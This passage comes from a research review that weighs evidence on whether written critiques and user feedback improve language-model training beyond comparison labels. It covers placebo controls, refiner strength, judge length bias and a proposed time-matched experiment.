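About a third of the 223 conversations contained feedback, but only the 18 messages that explained an error resemble the critiques that annotators write. Those messages came from at most about 8 percent of the conversations. A rephrased request can still be informative, because the change in wording may show what the answer missed. Feedback also seems to be growing more common. In a comparable dataset from 2019, an earlier team found only 11 instances in 100 conversations, although the chatbot made 48 errors.

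Finding this feedback automatically introduces much of the noise. The researchers asked Mixtral, an open language model, to pick out the relevant messages in the sample. It returned 134 instances, of which 58 (43 percent) matched the human annotation, and it found 57 percent of the cases the human annotator had marked. Some of the mismatches were debatable. For example, one user asked a model how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral treated this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator treated it as a new question. The researchers then ran the method on the whole collection and obtained about 174,000 instances, of which about 75,000 were real if the same error rate held.

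Training on this data improved models, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the feedback. The team fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently approved of, and human judges preferred the tuned models to the untuned ones in 69 to 81.5 percent of cases. But the untuned models had not learned to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data might have helped. When the team trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred it to the untuned model 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the model trained on approved answers. Further training on answers that users had criticized raised the figure to 79 percent. This training used only the users' approval or disapproval, not their explanations, so it shows little about the value of the text itself.

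Later studies reach different conclusions about whether the content of users' messages helps. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a large model wrote one new answer using the user's feedback and another from scratch. A reward model preferred the answers written from scratch. The paper's full title describes such feedback as "noisy as a learning signal".

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports the same ranking when a large model did the rewriting, but attributes it to a problem in the evaluation. It found that feedback significantly increased the share of changes that improved an answer's content rather than its style. This fits how people use chatbots, since a user often knows what they meant to ask and a strong model can only guess. Both experiments measured the quality of rewritten answers, though, and a better rewrite does not guarantee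 a better model after training.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) is one of two projects that have trained models on users' messages more directly. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, uses the feedback in ordinary conversations and each user's longer conversation history. The method outperformed strong baselines on reasoning and other tasks when the researchers measured results for individual users. Because it uses each user's history, its gains combine personalization with learning from feedback. The training data were fixed, so the experiment did not test the more ambitious plan of having a deployed model keep learning from its own users.

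*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) addresses the noise by deriving the training signal from the user's next message. If a user asks for a short email and then asks for 27 times 4, the second message contains no opinion of the email. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, the signal from such unrelated messages was close to zero, so they should have little effect on training even without filtering. Misleading messages are a harder problem, because a message that wrongly tells the model it made a mistake is still relevant to the answer.

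## How much of the gain comes from the critique itself

A critique usually takes more of an annotator's time than a comparison, so it is worth collecting only if its content causes the improvement. The refining model might have improved the text without a critique, a strong model may add knowledge that no annotator supplied, and judges may reward changes unrelated to the critique. The methods may also differ in training or in the number of attempts allowed. Researchers have controlled for most of these explanations, though rarely in the same study.

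### Rewriting without a critique

In the 2023 summarization study, Scheurer and colleagues also asked InstructGPT to improve its first summary without giving the model a critique. Judges compared each new version with the first summary, and crowd workers checked whether the new version addressed the main point of the annotator's critique.

| Version | Preferred to the first summary, percent | Main point fixed, percent |
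|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without a critique | 59.4 ± 2.1 | 30.8 ± 2.1 |
| Rewritten with the critique | 63.9 ± 2.0 | 49.6 ± 2.2 |
| Rewritten with the critique, best of five | 69.1 ± 1.9 | 57.4 ± 2.2 |
| Annotator's ideal summary | 83.2 ± 1.7 | 74.0 ± 1.9 |

The best refinements beat an even split by 19.1 points. Of these, 9.4 come from rewriting without the critique, 4.5 from reading it and 5.2 from selecting among refinements. Selection also depended on the critique, because it kept the refinement that best incorporated the feedback. The team did not test selection among five rewrites made without the critique, so the critique's share of the gain could be from about a quarter to a half.

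The 4.5-point gain in win rate is about 1.5 standard errors, if the two win rates are independent. The critique had a much clearer effect on content, raising the share of summaries that fixed the main point by 18.8 points. If each extra fix had raised a summary's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, the win rate would have risen by 9.4 points, about twice the observed gain. Evidently some fixes mattered little to the judges, or the refining model made something else worse while fixing the main point. The model also fixed the main point in 30.8 percent of cases without being told about it, so the critique was largely redundant for those summaries.

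Critiques accounted for more of the gain in the 2022 study. Scheurer and colleagues found that unaided rewrites were no better than the originals, winning 50.3 percent of the time. Critiques raised this to 60.5 percent, and choosing among 20 refinements raised it to 67.0. The selected refinements included at least one point from the critique 72 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for unaided rewrites. The critique's contribution fell from about 10 points in 2022 to 4.5 in the later study, mainly because unaided rewriting got better. The studies used different prompts, which may be enough to explain the drop. The 2022 critics were also told to say how to improve the summary, so their critiques probably gave the model more guidance.

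Neither study fine-tuned a model on unaided rewrites, nor did the span study by CH-Wang and colleagues. With 5,000 examples, ILF beat fine-tuning on unrevised summaries by 4 points, but that lead includes any gain that unaided rewrites would have produced. If the lead divides the same way as the refinements' advantage, critiques account for only 1 or 2 points of it, too little to detect with a standard error of 1.7 on each win rate.

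Jin and colleagues did train the missing arm. They trained models on three versions of their records: one with only the prompt and the revised answer, one that added the original flawed answer, and one that also added the critique. Human judges preferred the second model to the first 58.5 percent of the time, and the third to the second 54.0 percent of the time. Adding the flawed answer therefore helped more than adding the critique. With 486 prompts, the standard error on 54.0 is at least 2.3 points, so the critique's advantage could be due to chance. That advantage is close to the 4.5 points in the summarization study, although the tasks and models were quite different.

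### Critiques with little or no content

In an unaided rewrite, unlike in a refinement, the model sees no critique and gets no signal that something is wrong. A placebo, such as random feedback, can separate the effects of these two differences.

*iFlip* (2026) compares random feedback with no feedback in tests where a language model edits a text until a classifier gives it a different label. Random feedback raised the success rate from 74.2 to 79.4 percent for news articles, from 50.8 to 67.2 percent for one half of a sentence pair, and by less than a point for film reviews. It lowered the rate by 1.4 points for the other half of the sentence pair. The 16-point gain is larger than most of the gains that other studies attribute to critiques, so a study that doesn't test random feedback may attribute an effect of the prompt to the annotator.

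Feedback with very little content can also be useful. *ReFeed* (2025), a project on refining summaries, cites earlier findings that yes-or-no labels on faulty sentences, which an annotator could supply with a click, are enough to produce effective refinements. Jin and colleagues gave models either a detailed or a vague critique of 551 answers with planted errors, then scored the revisions from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the detailed critique. Their stronger model scored 4.90 when it had seen the detailed critique and 4.89 when it had seen only the vague one. Both scores are close to the maximum, though, and planted errors may be easy to find once a model knows roughly where to look.

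Other experiments suggest that the details of a critique do matter. *CriticGen* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to score an answer, give a reason, suggest a change and then rewrite the answer. With all these parts in the training data, 73.5 percent of its rewrites were improvements, compared with 60.5 percent without the reasons and 61.6 percent without the suggestions. The reasons and suggestions seem to be about equally important, which supports asking annotators for both.

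*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct control. A small student model answers a question, and a larger teacher model critiques the answer and writes a corrected version. The student is then trained to produce the corrected version from the question, its own answer and the critique. At test time it sees only the question. In controlled tests, the gains depended on how specific and relevant the critiques were. A pure placebo effect can't easily explain this, at least in mathematics, where a critique can point to a definite mistake.

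### The model that reads the critique

Before their summarization experiments, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether models could follow a critique at all. They used a program to generate sentences that called someone several insulting names and also a nice person. The model had to remove one, two or three of the insults and leave the rest unchanged. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

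GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters succeeded at most 8.2 percent of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5 percent of the time. Instruction tuning did not help, and the two largest tuned models succeeded 6.0 and 35.8 percent of the time. The instruction was unambiguous, although requiring an exact match is a harsh standard.

Comparison labels do not require such a capable model. When the team trained reward models on the same 5,000 labels, accuracy was 69.6 percent with 1.3 billion parameters, 73.4 percent with 13 billion and 74.2 percent with GPT-3's 175 billion, so a model over a hundred times smaller than GPT-3 was only 4.6 points less accurate. Best-of-64 still needed InstructGPT to write the summaries. When the refining model is strong, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the annotator. In both summarization studies, InstructGPT wrote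 the refinements and the team fine-tuned plain GPT-3 on them, so GPT-3 also learned InstructGPT's general skill at following instructions. Fine-tuning on unrevised InstructGPT summaries controls for this, and in the 2022 study it produced most of the improvement.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues included a similar control. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for one pass over 100,000 questions, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher. The student averaged 41.3 percent on five mathematics tests before this training, 43.7 percent after training on the teacher's own answers, and about 46.9 percent after training on corrected answers with critiques. So a little over half of the 5.6-point gain came from the critique procedure. The critique itself accounts for somewhat less than that, because the student in that arm also saw its own earlier answer, and the teacher's answers were corrections instead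 of fresh solutions.

### Whether stronger models need critiques less

Recent tests provide evidence that a stronger model can follow a critique more closely but can also find more of its own mistakes.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the word-removal test. It gave 19 models tasks that a program can check, such as writing a text of an exact length that contains certain phrases. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the dense Qwen3 models, success rose steadily with size, reaching 56.0 percent at 32 billion parameters. A Qwen3 model of nearly the same size that activates only part of its network at a time reached 40.0 percent. But Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8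 percent, so size alone does not determine how well a model uses feedback.

Llama 3.1 8B's advantage did not come from better first drafts. In a separate test on exact lengths, Jiang and colleagues had it and three other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters revise the same drafts, and Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher. The number of critiques a task needs therefore depends partly on the model doing the revising. The study measures how well models act on feedback, but it has no arm without feedback, so it cannot show how much the feedback adds.

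*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares revision with and without feedback. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Models revised their answers up to four times, either unaided or after being told which items they had missed.

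| Model | First answer, percent passing | Change after unaided revision, points | Change after revision with feedback, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | −0.3 | +28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | −0.1 | +65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | −0.3 | +58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | +2.1 | +79.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | +1.7 | +51.6 |

Revising without feedback produced almost no improvement for any model, while feedback helped the larger models much more than the smallest. Above about 70 billion parameters, the gain from feedback no longer increased consistently with model strength. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at revising their own work.

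The feedback in this benchmark was unusually valuable because it came from the scoring checklist. Lee and colleagues tested how much this mattered by showing two models the whole checklist without saying which items they had missed. Llama 3.1 70B then passed 48.2 percent of the problems, compared with 69.7 percent when it received the missed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8 percent, compared with 94.7 percent. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from knowing the criteria. In an annotation project, a person could write such a checklist once per prompt and reuse it for any number of outputs, which may be cheaper than critiquing each output.

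Two studies suggest stronger models benefit less from critiques. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a trained critic raised first-attempt success on competition programming problems by up to 106.1 percent for the model it was built from, but by 23.5 percent for a stronger one. These are relative improvements, which tend to be smaller for a model that already solves more problems.

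Ye and Benton (2026) ran the second study, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, on stories and research plans, with a model as the expert. Training on the expert's own scores raised the average score by 39 points for Qwen3-8B's stories and by 18 for Claude Haiku 4.5's research plans. Training with a weak grader and no expert feedback achieved about 3 of the 39 points and 7 of the 18. Written feedback could therefore add at most about 36 points for Qwen3-8B and 11 for Haiku. The tasks and experts also differed between the two models, so the smaller figure may not be due to Haiku's greater ability.

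These results are consistent with each other if the gain from a critique depends on what it contains. A strong model can probably notice by itself that a summary omits an important fact, so critiques of that kind should become less valuable as models improve. But a model cannot work out an unstated personal preference or a hidden marking scheme, and a stronger model will make better use of a critique that reveals one.

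### Length and the choice of judge

Scheurer and colleagues compared ways to choose among five refinements and found that taking the longest did about as well as using a trained reward model. The longest refinement beat a randomly chosen one 65.0 percent of the time. The other methods that needed no training, including five prompts that asked a language model to judge the refinements, reached at most 58.0 percent.

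The task explains part of this. InstructGPT's first summaries averaged 29 tokens, the annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41, and the limit was 48. Judges also had instructions to give coverage more weight than brevity, so a longer summary was often a better one. But most of the critiques concerned coverage and presumably asked for additions, so a critique might raise the win rate by making the refining model write more, regardless of what it asked for. Testing this would require an unaided rewrite of the same length as the refinement, which neither summarization study requested. Length is unlikely to explain every result, because the language model that Wang and colleagues trained with a critique-supervised judge won more comparisons while writing shorter answers.

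Model judges add another uncertainty. Jin and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 judge four of their comparisons.

| Comparison | Human judges, percent | GPT-4, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the flawed answer, against revised answers only | 58.5 | 68.8 |
| Training with the flawed answer and critique, against revised answers only | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| Training with the flawed answer and critique, against the flawed answer without a critique | 54.0 | 56.9 |
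| ChatGPT's answers after one revision, against the originals | 58.2 | 56.6 |

GPT-4's judgments showed a larger advantage than people's in three of the four rows, and the gap was widest in the first row, which involves no critiques. The human figures may also be too high, because the team counted only pairs on which at least three of five people agreed, which removes some close cases. In the last row GPT-4's figure was slightly lower than the human one, perhaps because GPT-4 tends to rate longer, more structured answers higher.

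In the span study, the AI judge seems to have favored extensive rewriting more than people did, although the human sample was small. People gave the model trained on first edits a 60-point Elo lead over the comparison-label model, and the AI judge gave it 59. But from first edits to full rewrites, the human score rose by 87 points and the AI judge's by 182. A study that uses only a model judge could therefore overstate the benefit of critiques that lead to extensive rewriting.

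### Unequal training and unequal attempts

Two methods can use the same number of annotations but train the model differently. The arms of the span study, for example, differed in their training objective and starting model, and nobody has measured how much those differences affected the results.

The summarization study used the same number of examples for each of its three fine-tuning arms. Scheurer and colleagues measured how far each model's outputs had drifted from those of the original GPT-3. The distance was 1.10 for refinements, 0.83 for unrevised summaries and 0.55 for annotators' summaries. They had expected refinements to change the model less than human summaries did, because refinements were closer to GPT-3's own style. They suggest that the larger shift may partly explain ILF's better results. If so, longer training on the other summaries might have closed some of the gap.

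Differences in computation at test time can be just as important. Best-of-64 had 64 attempts at each summary. Jin and colleagues' method generates a critique and a new answer in each round of revision, so their 65.9 percent win rate over ChatGPT after five rounds took ten generated texts for each original answer. They did not test whether ChatGPT would have improved as much by writing ten more answers and letting a reward model choose the best. Critique-Guided Distillation avoids this problem because the student answers in one pass, like the models it is compared with.

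### Which studies held what equal

The table lists the main experiments that compared written feedback with something else. "Partly" means the study came close to equal conditions or matched only some conditions.

| Study and comparison | Annotators | Outputs | Minutes | Base model | Loss | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues (2023), ILF against best-of-64 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
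| CH-Wang and colleagues, marked passages against comparison labels | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, phrases against comparisons for a robot arm | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues, revisions with and without critiques | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues, labels with and without critiques | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
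| *EnGRICH*, labels with 0 to 12,000 critiques | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| He and colleagues, judgements with and without spoken reasons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No training | No |
| Ye and Benton, written feedback against scores | Same model | Partly | No human time | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the studies in the first three rows compare text with comparison labels as alternatives. The robot study is the best matched of these, but its task is very different from writing. The studies in the next four rows hold more things equal, mainly because they add text to annotations that both arms share. None of them gave the arm without text the extra time that annotators spent writing, which could have been used to collect more labels. In the last row, a model wrote the feedback, so there was no annotator time to match.

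### An experiment that would hold them all equal

A fair test could use short summaries again, since their annotation times are known. The same annotators would do both kinds of work on different posts, in random order, timed from when they opened each post. Each method would get the same number of hours. At the 2023 speeds, 100 hours is enough for about 5,850 comparisons or 1,970 critiques.

The model being trained would write the first summaries and the refinements, so that no stronger model could add its own knowledge. The experiment would need at least five arms:

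1. Comparison labels on two summaries of the same post.
2. Critiques, with each refinement paired against the original summary.
3. Unaided rewrites of the same length as the refinements, also paired against the originals.
4. Refinements from shuffled critiques, each written about a different post.
5. Comparison labels in which annotators choose between a summary and its unaided rewrite.

The fifth arm may be the strongest alternative to critiques, because pairing an answer with its improved version helped so much in the span study. If unaided rewrites provide similar pairs, annotators could check them by quickly choosing the better answer, without writing anything.

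Every arm would start from the same model and produce one summary per post at test time. The arms would be compared under the same loss, but since some losses suit some kinds of pairs better, the researchers should run every arm with each loss and publish all the results, not just the best one for each arm. They should also repeat training with several random seeds, then rerun everything with a stronger refining model to measure how much that model contributes.

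New human judges would compare the summaries without knowing which arm produced them. The critique's own effect seems to be about 4 points of win rate, and reliably detecting a 54 percent win rate takes about 1,200 judgements, or about 20 hours of work at the 2023 pace. That is more than twice as many judgements as Jin and colleagues had, but little work compared with the annotation. Repeating the experiment with budgets of 10 and 1,000 hours would show whether critiques have an advantage only on small datasets, as their supporters would expect.
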